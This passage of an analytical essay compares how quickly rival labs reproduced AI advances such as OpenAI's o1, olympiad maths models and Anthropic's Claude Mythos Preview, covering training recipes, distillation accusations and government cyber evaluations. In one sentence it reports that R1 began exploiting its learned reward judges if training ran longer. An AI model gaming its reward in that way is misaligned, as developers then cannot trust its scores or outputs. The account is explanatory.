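1. *Rewritten chains.* R1-Zero answered several thousand varied problems, and a filter kept the correct and readable attempts. Annotators put some of the chains into a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on this set.
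2. *Reinforcement learning on reasoning.* This repeated the R1-Zero procedure, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. That reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, and DeepSeek accepted the loss for the sake of readability.
3. *A large supervised stage.* The improved model wrote many answers, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added roughly 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and similar work, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole set.
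4. *Reinforcement learning on everything.* This stage added learned judges of helpfulness and safety to the rule-based rewards. DeepSeek used the general data in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit the judges if the training went on longer.

| Model | Stage just finished | AIME 2024 | Graduate science (GPQA) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
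| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning from the base model | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | Rewritten chains | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | First reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | Large supervised stage | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Second reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

Together, the four stages raised R1's AIME score only 1.9 points above R1-Zero's, and R1 did worse than R1-Zero at graduate-level science. The stages did make the model follow instructions and write readable prose. So the simplest part of the recipe, which produced R1-Zero, was enough to match o1 at maths, and a laboratory that wanted reasoning only for its own research could have stopped there.

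The conversational stage also affects how much outsiders can infer from R1's visible chains of thought. R1's habits of checking its work and changing its approach emerged in training, but its chatty first-person style came largely from DeepSeek's editing, as the researchers acknowledge.

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and training R1 took about 80 more hours on the same chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek puts the total cost at $294,000, including creating the supervised data. This excludes pretraining V3 and the trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model whose results led the team to scale up.

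Those final training runs took less than 12 of the 130 days. DeepSeek probably spent some of the remaining time waiting for V3, which it released only in December. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a newsletter report on R1, notes that the November preview had fewer parameters than R1. DeepSeek may therefore have had the method working on a smaller model some time before January, in which case part of R1's lag was due to the base model, not to copying o1.

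Some of the remaining time must have gone into settings that outsiders could not have inferred from o1's behavior. One example is the limit that GRPO places on a single update. The algorithm stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it exceeds a certain multiple of what it was when the model wrote the attempt. DeepSeek set that multiple at 11 for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. A lower setting cut off the learning signal for many tokens, and a higher one could make training unstable. In its list of contributors, DeepSeek credits one researcher with proposing the large value and two more with helping to show that it mattered.

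### What Moonshot did differently

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its own method the same week. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports a model that scores 77.5% on AIME and handles images as well as text. The blogger morluto, who dates both releases to 20 January, writes that R1 largely overshadowed Kimi k1.5.

Both teams rewarded correct final answers and let the chains grow, but their recipes part company on much of the rest.

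Moonshot prompted a model to produce a small set of long, verified solutions that included planning, reflection and the exploration of alternatives, then fine-tuned on them before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had shown that a team could skip this supervised warm-up.

Moonshot's learning algorithm was a variant of mirror descent, but its core resembles GRPO. It subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the spread of rewards, and adds a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one.

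Moonshot also worried about cost. Its model's answers grew much longer in training, as R1-Zero's did, so it added a reward for brevity. Among attempts at the same problem, a correct attempt of length *len* earned an extra

λ = 0.5 − (len − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts, and a weighting factor set how much this counted. Suppose that three correct attempts run to 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens. They earn +0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer could lose by being long but could not gain by being short. Because the penalty slowed learning at first, the team switched it on only after an initial phase without it.

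One very long attempt could hold up a whole batch, so Moonshot limited each attempt to a fixed number of tokens per round. The system saved unfinished attempts and continued them in the next round.

The teams also chose their problems differently. Moonshot excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, because a model can get these right through bad reasoning. It also had a model guess each answer eight times without reasoning, and dropped the problem if any guess was right. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Both models reached about the same level, so a follower evidently did not need to find one exact set of choices.

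To check maths answers, Moonshot trained a model to recognise when two expressions are equivalent, such as a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2). A version that reasoned before judging was right 98.5% of the time in spot checks, against about 84% for a version that only returned a score. DeepSeek avoided this kind of learned judge for reasoning problems, but Moonshot's checked only the final answer.

### What neither team needed

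Both teams trained without tree search, a scorer for individual steps, or a value network (a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going). Outsiders had concentrated on these components in September and October 2024.

Kimi Team explain that they dropped the search tree because a model can search within one long chain of text, where it writes out its attempts, judges them and chooses among them. A longer chain amounts to more search steps, which is why the team put so much effort into handling length.

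Kimi Team left out the value network partly because they hypothesized that it would discourage the model from learning to recover from mistakes. An accurate value network would mark down a faulty step in a half-finished solution, so the model would learn to avoid it. But a model that takes the faulty step, notices the error and still reaches the right answer has practised recovery, which it will need on harder problems. If only the final answer counts, training reinforces the recovery along with everything else in the chain of reasoning. Leaving out the network also made training much more efficient.

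### After R1

After 20 January 2025, other developers had a training method to follow as well as a model to observe. DeepSeek also released the weights of several smaller models, and its licence allowed others to train on R1's outputs. Small groups reported results within days.

The quickest was TinyZero, which Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley published four days after R1. They applied the R1-Zero procedure to a 3-billion-parameter model and a single game, Countdown, in which the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. The model began to propose solutions, check them and try again, and the group put the cost at under $30. Countdown suits the method unusually well because a program can check any answer instantly.

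Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, launched Open-R1 eight days after R1's release. The project aimed to recreate what DeepSeek had not released, mainly the training data and code. Its first large release, in February, was a set of 220,000 maths problems with solutions generated by R1.

The s1 project, also from January, attracted the most attention. Muennighoff and colleagues wanted the simplest way to build a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted items and every question that either of two ordinary models could solve. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long chains of thought.

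They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on the 1,000 examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, compared with 147,000 for R1-Zero and R1 on a slightly different chip. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15. Only about 54% of the 1,000 training answers were correct. They allowed this on purpose because they wanted the model to learn the process of long reasoning.

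They got two more problems right by making the model think longer before answering. Whenever the model was about to stop thinking, the program suppressed the stop signal and appended the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. The benefit levelled off after about six repetitions, and more could trap the model in loops.

Muennighoff and colleagues presented s1 as a reproduction of o1's most striking property, accuracy that rises with thinking time. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple: An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributed the rise mostly to s1's ability to cut the model's thinking short. A model that has to answer early does worse, so accuracy rises with length even if extra thinking adds almost nothing at the top. Models that learned to think longer through reinforcement learning, such as R1, do exceed their earlier best. On this analysis, s1 reproduced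 the upward slope of OpenAI's plot but not much of o1's ability to improve by thinking longer.

### Why the two episodes are hard to compare

Copying took 130 days when the method was secret and four to eleven days when it was published, but the difference can't be credited to the recipe alone, because the projects that followed R1 attempted something much smaller. DeepSeek and Moonshot built models that equalled o1 across mathematics, coding and much of science. TinyZero learned one game. s1 scored 56.7% on AIME, well above o1-preview, but only 59.6% on graduate science, where o1-preview scored 73.3%.

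s1 is also weak evidence about R1's recipe, because it did not use it. The group used no reinforcement learning, and its examples came from Gemini. Its authors describe the R1 models as released at the same time as their own work. The project depended on an open base model and on a commercial model that let outsiders read its reasoning, and both existed before R1.

Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison allows a rough estimate of how much access to R1's outputs helped. The following four models all have 32 billion parameters and learned from a stronger model's chains of thought.

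| Model | Source of the chains | Examples | AIME 2024 | Source model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ preview | 17,000 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| s1 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Bespoke-32B | R1 | 17,000 | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| R1 distilled (DeepSeek's own) | R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 79.8% |

Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B used the same number of examples, but Bespoke-32B, which used R1's chains, scored 20 points higher. The teams may also have chosen problems differently, so R1's chains may not explain the whole gap. In all four cases, distillation was a very cheap way to come close to a model that someone else had built, but the copy stayed below its source.

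It is fairer to compare efforts of similar ambition. Twenty-six days after o1-preview, and with no recipe to follow, Qin and colleagues had a small model that gained modestly from long chains of thought. After R1, small groups needed four to eleven days to get a partial effect, though theirs was closer to full replication. By this comparison, the published recipe, open weights and readable chains of thought together saved two or three weeks. The saving in effort was much larger, because nobody after January had to build a search tree to learn that it was unnecessary.

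## Did the release cause the copying, or would others have arrived anyway?

Three explanations fit the order of events. If o1 served as an *existence proof*, rivals saw that the approach worked, decided to invest serious money in it and found the method themselves. If rivals relied on *distillation*, they trained their models on text from OpenAI's models, so they needed access to o1 as well as news of it. If rivals made an *independent discovery*, some were already heading for the same method, and the release changed at most when they published.

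More than one of these explanations can be true of a single company. DeepSeek might have had its learning algorithm ready, been encouraged by OpenAI's charts and also trained on some of OpenAI's outputs. But the explanations lead to different predictions, especially for a laboratory that conceals its next advance.

| | Existence proof | Distillation | Independent discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Little serious effort, even among people who had heard the rumours | No comparable models | Papers and experiments on the same method |
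| After the release | A change of priorities, then models built by differing recipes | Models close to o1 and usually a little below it | The best-prepared companies arrive first |
| If OpenAI had announced o1 but withheld it | Copying almost as fast | Much slower | Little change |
| If OpenAI had revealed nothing | Much slower | Much slower | Little change |

### Ten months of rumour

In the 295 days between the Q* reports and the release of o1-preview, no rival showed a comparable model. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google all did in the next 110 days, up to the end of 2024.

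They already had plenty of ideas about what to try. According to *OpenAI o1* (2024), a post on Li Bojie's blog 01.me from the month of the release, people had guessed most things about o1 except its name, including the use of reinforcement learning to teach models better chains of thought. The release let people test the model, which they could not do with a rumour. Li tried it and found that OpenAI had not exaggerated. It scored over 120 out of 150 on that year's Chinese college entrance maths paper in ten minutes.

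Even at OpenAI, the researcher Jason Wei called o1-mini the most surprising research result he had seen in the past year, because a small model had scored above 60% on AIME (quoted in Willison, 2024). Wei said he could not "spill the secret". Competitors with only rumours to go on would have had even less reason to expect such a score.

A rough calculation shows how strong the clustering of rival models is as evidence. If the release had no influence, and each of the four models was equally likely to appear on any of the 405 days from the Q* reports to the end of 2024, the chance that all four would appear in the last 110 days is (110/405)⁴, or about 1 in 180.

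But rivals may not have been able to build such models for most of that time. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, a set of teaching notes on reasoning models, mentions several sources for the view that this kind of training became viable only with pretrained models from about 2024 onwards. If suitable models existed only from 1 July 2024, the chance rises to (110/183)⁴, or about 1 in 8, which is an unremarkable coincidence. The 1 July date is only an illustration, but it shows that the inference depends heavily on when suitable models became available, which outsiders don't know.

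Both figures are also based on the assumption that the companies acted independently, but they watch each other closely. A laboratory with a half-finished reasoning model in August 2024 had little reason to show it until OpenAI had created a market for such models. The announcements may therefore be clustered more closely in time than the work behind them.

### What the followers said

Two days after o1-preview appeared, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told an audience in Tianjin that it represented a paradigm shift. He said developers had run out of natural text to train on and were turning to reinforcement learning to recreate thought processes and so generate more data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI start-up founder hails ‘important improvement’ in OpenAI’s newest model*. Geopolitechs' *Founder of Moonshot AI on OpenAI's o1 model and its new paradigm*, an account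 of the same talk, reports computing power as a second bottleneck, with 32,000 chips as the upper limit at the time. On 19 September, Jiang Daxin, founder of another Chinese developer, StepFun, also described o1 as part of a paradigm shift (Futu, 2024).

Moonshot launched k0-math 63 days after Yang's talk. At the launch, he argued that the scaling law, the observation that models improve predictably with more resources, still held, but that developers were now scaling something different. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* describes a shift from model size to reasoning through reinforcement learning.

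The existence proof explanation predicts this sequence. However, two days is very little time to form a theory of what comes after pretraining, so Yang had probably been thinking along these lines already. He also had a commercial reason to welcome a new paradigm. KrASIA describes growing doubts about whether Chinese start-ups could make money, and a change of method gives a small company a new chance to compete with larger ones.

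Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi k1.5*, is better evidence because it describes the state of the field when the team was working. The team wrote that earlier published work on scaling up reinforcement learning "has not produced competitive results". Researchers often say this about previous research, but here the published record supports the claim, since DeepSeek's February 2024 experiments had brought only modest gains.

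Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a more candid account in *DeepSeek*, which includes translated notes from a closed meeting of Chinese AI researchers and investors held six days after R1's release. One of the unnamed speakers said that getting from o1 to R1 would not be easy, but that a follower can "see what the finish line looks like", check its progress against intermediate markers and aim from the first day at a result that somebody else has proved possible. The notes also give a rule of thumb, with no calculation behind it, that a follower needs about a tenth of an explorer's computing power, because explorers have to train many models to find the one that works.

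The same notes contain another explanation for how quickly R1 appeared. According to them, the architecture of reasoning models had hardly changed from that of earlier language models, and the task "was not particularly difficult". If that is right, the followers were quick mainly because the method was easy to find, and a company could have found it without first seeing that it was possible. The notes include both explanations, and the participants do not seem to have had to choose between them.

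Moonshot's reaction to R1 is a useful parallel because a freelance journalist later interviewed the staff about it. Liu (2026), whom the company let observe its offices for 100 hours, describes a meeting about Lunar New Year marketing on Christmas Eve 2024 that lasted until about 4 a.m. Moonshot was then spending tens of millions of yuan a month on advertising. After R1 became famous a month later, the company narrowed its focus to its own model. One researcher there said that "in a way, DeepSeek saved us". DeepSeek had shown that an obscure Chinese start-up could win respect around the world if its model was good enough.

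R1 changed how much Moonshot thought a strong model was worth. The company already knew how to train a reasoning model, since it had published one of about the same quality on the same day. By Liu's account, o1 had not persuaded Moonshot as a whole of a strong model's worth, even though its researchers had acted on it and shipped k0-math by November. A company's researchers can therefore work on an advance for months while management's attention and much of the money go elsewhere. Liu adds that no outsider knows exactly what the co-founders discussed, so the link between R1 and the change of strategy rests on what employees inferred.

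Sam Altman gave a similar explanation for a later episode, when several companies' coding agents became useful at about the same time. In a 2026 interview transcribed by CEO Interviews, he said that OpenAI had often wondered why this happened. He credited better models, feedback from people using them for code, and enough data, and added that "once you know something's possible, it's much easier to go do it with vigor". He did not say how much these shared causes contributed relative to the existence proof.

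### The distillation dispute

Within days of R1's release, people were publicly suggesting that DeepSeek had copied directly from OpenAI. In *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said in a television interview that there was "substantial evidence" of this. Sacks did not describe the evidence. OpenAI declined to give Nolan details, but its spokesperson said that companies in China and elsewhere were constantly trying to distill the models of leading American developers. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating.

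Public discussion merged two accusations against DeepSeek. The first was that V3, the model underlying R1, had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's ordinary chat models. According to Nolan, rumours of distillation had begun with V3 in December. The second was that R1 had learned to reason from examples that o1 wrote. Only the second accusation matters for the effect of o1's release, because OpenAI had been selling access to its chat models long before September 2024, and DeepSeek could have used them to train V3 even if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

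DeepSeek answered the accusation about o1 during peer review of its *Nature* paper. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a September 2025 *Nature* news report reprinted in Scientific American. They conceded that the base model had trained on text from the web and so must have taken in some AI-generated material. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot check the denial directly.

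Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees and an engineer at Hugging Face, the company behind the Open-R1 project, said he could not be 100% sure that R1 was trained without OpenAI examples. But other labs had tried to repeat the recipe, and their results suggested it was good enough not to need them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

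Tunstall's argument cannot settle whether DeepSeek used o1's output in late 2024, because a company can take a shortcut it doesn't need. But for the causal question, it matters more whether the shortcut was necessary, and the reproductions are good evidence that it was not. If several groups can reach high scores through reinforcement learning alone, followers could have matched o1 at maths without using its output.

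DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero also suggests that V3-Base had not absorbed much of o1's style from the web. R1-Zero reached its scores without worked solutions, and it began to write "wait" often only late in training. If V3-Base had already absorbed the style, the habit would probably have appeared sooner. There was also little to absorb, because OpenAI hid nearly all of o1's chains. This evidence is weaker than the reproductions because it depends on DeepSeek having described its training honestly.

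Distillation was nevertheless a practical way to come close to o1-preview. The Shanghai group that had spent its first weeks on tree search tried it in November 2024. They gave o1 hard problems through OpenAI's paid service, collected its long solutions, and fine-tuned a base model on tens of thousands of them. This model beat o1-preview on AIME without tree search or reinforcement learning. They published the result partly to protest that many groups claiming to have replicated o1 put quick gains ahead of openness about their methods. They suspected that some of these groups had used distillation without disclosing it.

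The November previews are hard to interpret. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all announced models before publishing how they had trained them, and a university group had just shown that copying was enough to reach the same level on maths. Even a higher AIME score than o1-preview's does not rule out distillation, because a follower could have learned from o1-mini, which was stronger on that test. The case against distillation is much stronger for R1 and Kimi k1.5, whose developers published their training methods.

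OpenAI probably took the risk of copying seriously, because it hid its models' full chains of thought even though this annoyed paying customers. Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), a repost of a news report, records that OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said at the end of January 2025 that showing the whole chain of thought "leads to competitive distillation". But Weil also promised to show much more very soon, and Altman said that DeepSeek had pushed OpenAI to consider it. DeepSeek's R1 showed its reasoning in full, which made OpenAI's models less attractive by comparison.

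The accusations continued in 2026, when Anthropic published a post on detecting and preventing distillation attacks that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax. The writer Gwern's bibliography, *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, puts the scale at over 16 million conversations from over 24,000 fake accounts. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and we can't tell from the volume of conversations how much anyone gained from them. If the accusation is right, two of the companies still found it worthwhile to collect a rival's outputs after publishing working methods for training reasoning models. They would then have been using distillation to save money and catch up in new areas, which has no bearing on how they first learned to train such models.

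### Was DeepSeek already on its way?

Shortly after R1 appeared, Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that its paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" OpenAI had found on the way to o1. This was a notable concession from the leader in a week when OpenAI was hinting at copying, but it was limited, because Chen credited DeepSeek with some of the ideas and did not say when it had them. His description would also fit a team that studied OpenAI's plots in September and then worked out the training for itself. That would not be independent discovery in the strict sense, where a follower has no information from the leader.

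Evidence from before the release is more useful, and there is more of it for DeepSeek than for any other follower. Comparing DeepSeek's February 2024 tests of GRPO with its training of R1-Zero shows what still had to change.

| | February 2024 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 7 billion parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion work on each token |
| Longest attempt allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, then 65,536 |
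| Attempts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Result | MATH from 46.8% to 51.7% | AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9% |
| DeepSeek's reading of it | More dependable on problems within reach | New reasoning habits emerge |

Both columns have the same learning algorithm. The largest differences are a stronger model and far more room to write, neither of which required a new idea. They did require someone to believe that a bigger run would keep improving results. DeepSeek's researchers doubted this in February 2024 but had changed their minds by November. OpenAI's plots would have been an excellent reason to change their minds, but so would a successful experiment of their own that summer, and neither paper gives a date for the change.

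Moonshot arrived on the same day with a different algorithm and a different choice of problems, which shows that the method was within reach of a capable team. It doesn't show that o1 was unnecessary, because both teams had seen the o1 announcement four months earlier and may have learned from it that a solution existed.

### Google and Anthropic

If reasoning models were simply the next step for the whole industry, the companies with the most money, chips and researchers should have taken it first. Google and Anthropic had far more of all three than DeepSeek, but both released their reasoning models after DeepSeek's preview.

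Google's preview came out 29 days after DeepSeek's, a smaller gap than critics sometimes suggest, and scored slightly higher on AIME. Anthropic's first reasoning model came 96 days after DeepSeek's preview, but the rumour of a two-week copy suggests that it could have come sooner. Anthropic may have been testing the model, waiting for a version that also suited its customers, or using it internally. The notes of Schneider and colleagues include a remark that big companies' models "aren't weak" but that the companies have to keep a low profile and cannot release too often. They also include a remark that OpenAI and Anthropic may have thought their computing power was more valuable elsewhere.

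If the delays were real, though, and both companies were behind, that would count against the idea that every leading laboratory was about to finish anyway, but not against the narrower claim that DeepSeek had a head start. The existence proof also does not by itself explain the order of arrival, because all of these companies saw the same announcement on the same day. To explain why DeepSeek was among the first, we also need something specific to DeepSeek, such as its earlier experiments with GRPO or its decision to work only on language. According to the notes, it gave up several other lines of work, including models that handle images.

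Preparation and focus best explain the order in which companies arrived, while the release best explains when they arrived. Neither explanation works very well for both. In August 2024, DeepSeek looked exactly like a company that had prepared but saw no reason to hurry.

### Who gains from which account

Nearly everyone quoted on this question has something to gain from one of the answers. OpenAI benefits if the public believes that followers relied on its outputs, because DeepSeek's success then looks less like a failure of OpenAI's lead. Its spokesperson's statement about distillation then turned to the importance of working with the US government to protect American technology. DeepSeek benefits if people see R1 as original research, and it also had a reason to deny distillation, which would have breached OpenAI's terms of service. The Chinese investors who discussed why followers need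 a tenth of the computing power were talking about companies they might fund.

Remarks that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as Chen's acknowledgement of DeepSeek's ideas and DeepSeek's admission about AI-generated text in its base model. Tunstall had little to gain from either side's version, although his employer had put effort into showing that the recipe worked.

Greenblatt's secondhand report that OpenAI underestimated its lead fits the existence proof account. But the report also comes from the leader's side, and employees of a company that was publicly overtaken may prefer to remember that it had a large lead and gave it away.

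Hindsight also makes testimony about motives less reliable. By 2025 everyone knew that reinforcement learning had worked, and a founder who had been cautiously interested in it a year earlier could sincerely recall having been convinced. Dated evidence from before September 2024, such as a laboratory's monthly records of the chips and people assigned to this work, would be much more persuasive, but no laboratory has published such records.

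### Which parts of the lag the release shortened

The release probably had its largest effect on rivals' decisions to pursue the method. Rivals had known the general approach for months, as Li's post shows, and DeepSeek had a suitable algorithm, yet no rival had shown a competitive model. Within a week of the release, the founders of two Chinese developers were calling it a new paradigm, and one of the two companies released a product two months later. The clustering of previews, the remarks about a visible finish line and DeepSeek's discouraging results from February are all consistent with developers having the idea but giving it too few resources.

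Companies could also learn more quickly that the advance existed, though this effect is harder to separate from the decision. After the release, an engineer could check in an afternoon what rumours had left uncertain. This saved the most time for companies with the worst informal sources, probably those outside San Francisco.

The release had a mixed effect on *finding the method*. The plots encouraged followers to train for longer, the samples encouraged longer attempts, and Wei's surprise at o1-mini was a public sign that a small model was enough to start with. On 4 October, after the release, OpenAI had three of o1's contributors discuss on its public forum how reinforcement learning had taught the model to split up problems and correct its errors. But the same hints misled some outsiders, and DeepSeek and Moonshot still had to find out for themselves which components they could leave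 out.

The release helped least with *building the system*, at least for the companies that matched the full o1. They had already pretrained their own models, and Tunstall's judgement implies that they did not need OpenAI's outputs. The Shanghai experiment showed that a small group with no such model of its own could use access to o1 to skip most of the building and still get a model about as good as o1-preview at maths.

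The claim that rivals would not have followed quickly without the release is most plausible for companies that had published no work of this kind before September. It is least plausible for DeepSeek, which already had the algorithm and a checker and was about to finish a base model strong enough to use them.

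## What happens when a result is announced but the model is withheld?

After o1's release, rivals had both the news of the result and a model they could use. To see how much the news alone helps rivals copy an advance, we need cases where a developer announced a result but withheld the system.

The table has four such cases and one in which the follower had only a rumour.

| Result | What outsiders got | First comparable system | Lag | Had the follower started earlier? |
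|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein shapes, early December 2020 | Contest scores and an outline of the design | RoseTTAFold, University of Washington | About six and a half months to a preprint | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-improving system, 14 May 2025 | A paper on the method and results | OpenEvolve, an open reimplementation | About a week, on one test problem | Not as far as anyone knows |
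| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model, 19 July 2025 | A score and written proofs | Google's olympiad model; later DeepSeekMath-V2 | 2 days; 131 days | Google yes, DeepSeek partly |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic, 7 April 2026 | Scores, and access for chosen partners | GPT-5.5, OpenAI | 16 days | Yes |
| A mathematical result on fluid equations, September 2026 | A partly false rumour | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | 4 days from the rumour | It had the model; the rest is disputed |

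### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than two weeks after a press leak revealed the model. It published test scores but gave access only to organisations that would use the model to find security flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme began with roughly 50 partners, and about 150 more were to join from June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

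Rivals could see from Mythos Preview's scores where they were behind. R&D World compared the scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was already on sale. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. On that year's US maths olympiad problems they were almost level, at 97.6% and 95.2%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own access to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

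OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the Mythos announcement. In AISI's tests, it also completed The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. By then AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished a second simulated network that no earlier model had completed. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. If both had the same true success rate, a gap at least this wide could turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. On AISI's separate set of short tasks, both models scored too close to perfect for the tasks to measure the difference between them well.

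Sixteen days is too short to train a large model from scratch, and OpenAI had started long before. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* that Sam Altman told staff in a late-March memo that initial development of the company's next major model was complete. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, this meant that pretraining was finished, and Altman expected a very strong model within a few weeks. The memo went out a few days before the Mythos leak. GPT-5.5 was presumably that model, since it came out about a month later.

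So this was parallel work. The announcement could still have affected the last stage, for instance by hurrying the release or leading OpenAI to do more tuning on security tasks, but there is no public evidence of either. Anthropic did not expect to be alone for long. In leaked drafts described in The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the company wrote that Mythos "presages an upcoming wave" of models able to exploit software flaws.

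Some competitors also had access to the withheld model. Anthropic's (2026) list of launch partners includes Google, which builds rival models, and Microsoft, which had long been OpenAI's main backer. The company that caught up in April was not on the list. Partners that use the model to find bugs see how it behaves but learn little about how Anthropic trained it.

### Open models on the same tasks

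Developers who publish their models' weights took longer to catch up. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones. It found the closed model that an open one equalled and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of 4 months. On the simulated networks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a gap of nearly 7 months. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

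All of those closed models had been on sale, so the 4 to 7 months describe how long followers take when they can use the model they are trying to match. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Four to seven months after the Mythos announcement would be early August to early November 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the strongest open model to appear near the start of that window. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American government evaluation, in which K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at writing exploits.

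K3's shortfall is not good evidence of the effect of withholding Mythos, because anyone could buy access to GPT-5.5 from April, within OpenAI's safeguards, and it was about as capable on AISI's tests. For at most sixteen days, outsiders knew a model could do this but had none they could use.

### The olympiad models

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. Contestants must write proofs, so a program cannot mark them by comparing a final answer with a known one. The contest therefore tested whether the training behind o1 and R1 could extend to work that cannot be marked this way.

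On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports a score of 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and describes the model as a general-purpose reasoner. OpenAI published the proofs and said a little about the approach, but did not expect to release anything at that level for months. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score from an advanced version of Gemini, and the olympiad's own coordinators had graded DeepMind's entry.

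The two-day lag comes from the contest calendar, not from the time Google took to build its model. Both companies were waiting for the same exam, and everyone working on the problem had reason to publish in the same week. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also entered that summer with a system that wrote proofs in a formal language.

Others followed more quickly, without a new model. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang of UCLA had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google was already selling, write a solution, improve it, check it and correct it in a loop. Within days of the announcements, they reported that it had also solved five of the six problems, though in their first version they had hinted at the right technique on two of them. The ability was largely present in a public model but took effort to bring out. News of a gold medal is a good reason to make that effort, although Huang and Yang may well have planned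 theirs before the contest.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is the clearest example of a follower building a model. DeepSeek released it with open weights on 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, and reported that it had solved five of the six problems. DeepSeek's R1 had appeared 130 days after the release of o1-preview. The near match is a coincidence, and both cases come from one company, but they give no sign that followers are slower when the leader withholds the model.

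DeepSeek's paper describes how the company trained a model to write proofs without an answer key. It first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Verifiers can report faults that don't exist, so another model checked the listed faults, and the verifier received a lower reward when they weren't real. DeepSeek then used the verifier's scores to reward the model that writes proofs. That model also had to grade its own proofs, and it received less reward when its grade differed from the verifier's. If it gave a proof 1 and the verifier gave 0.5, it received only half the credit for self-assessment. This encouraged it to find and fix its mistakes before submitting a proof.

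Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's or Google's model worked in a similar way. DeepSeek also had relevant experience, having published work on learned judges in April 2025, three months before the olympiad, and built a line of models for formal proofs. It tested its model on the exam later than the others, and by November the solutions were widely available online, so the same 35 points were easier to score than in July.

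### AlphaEvolve

Unlike with the olympiad models, Google DeepMind published the method behind AlphaEvolve. The system improves computer programs by trial and selection. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs found so far in a prompt and asks a Gemini model to suggest a change. It runs the changed program, scores it, and keeps it if it scores well. It repeats this many times.

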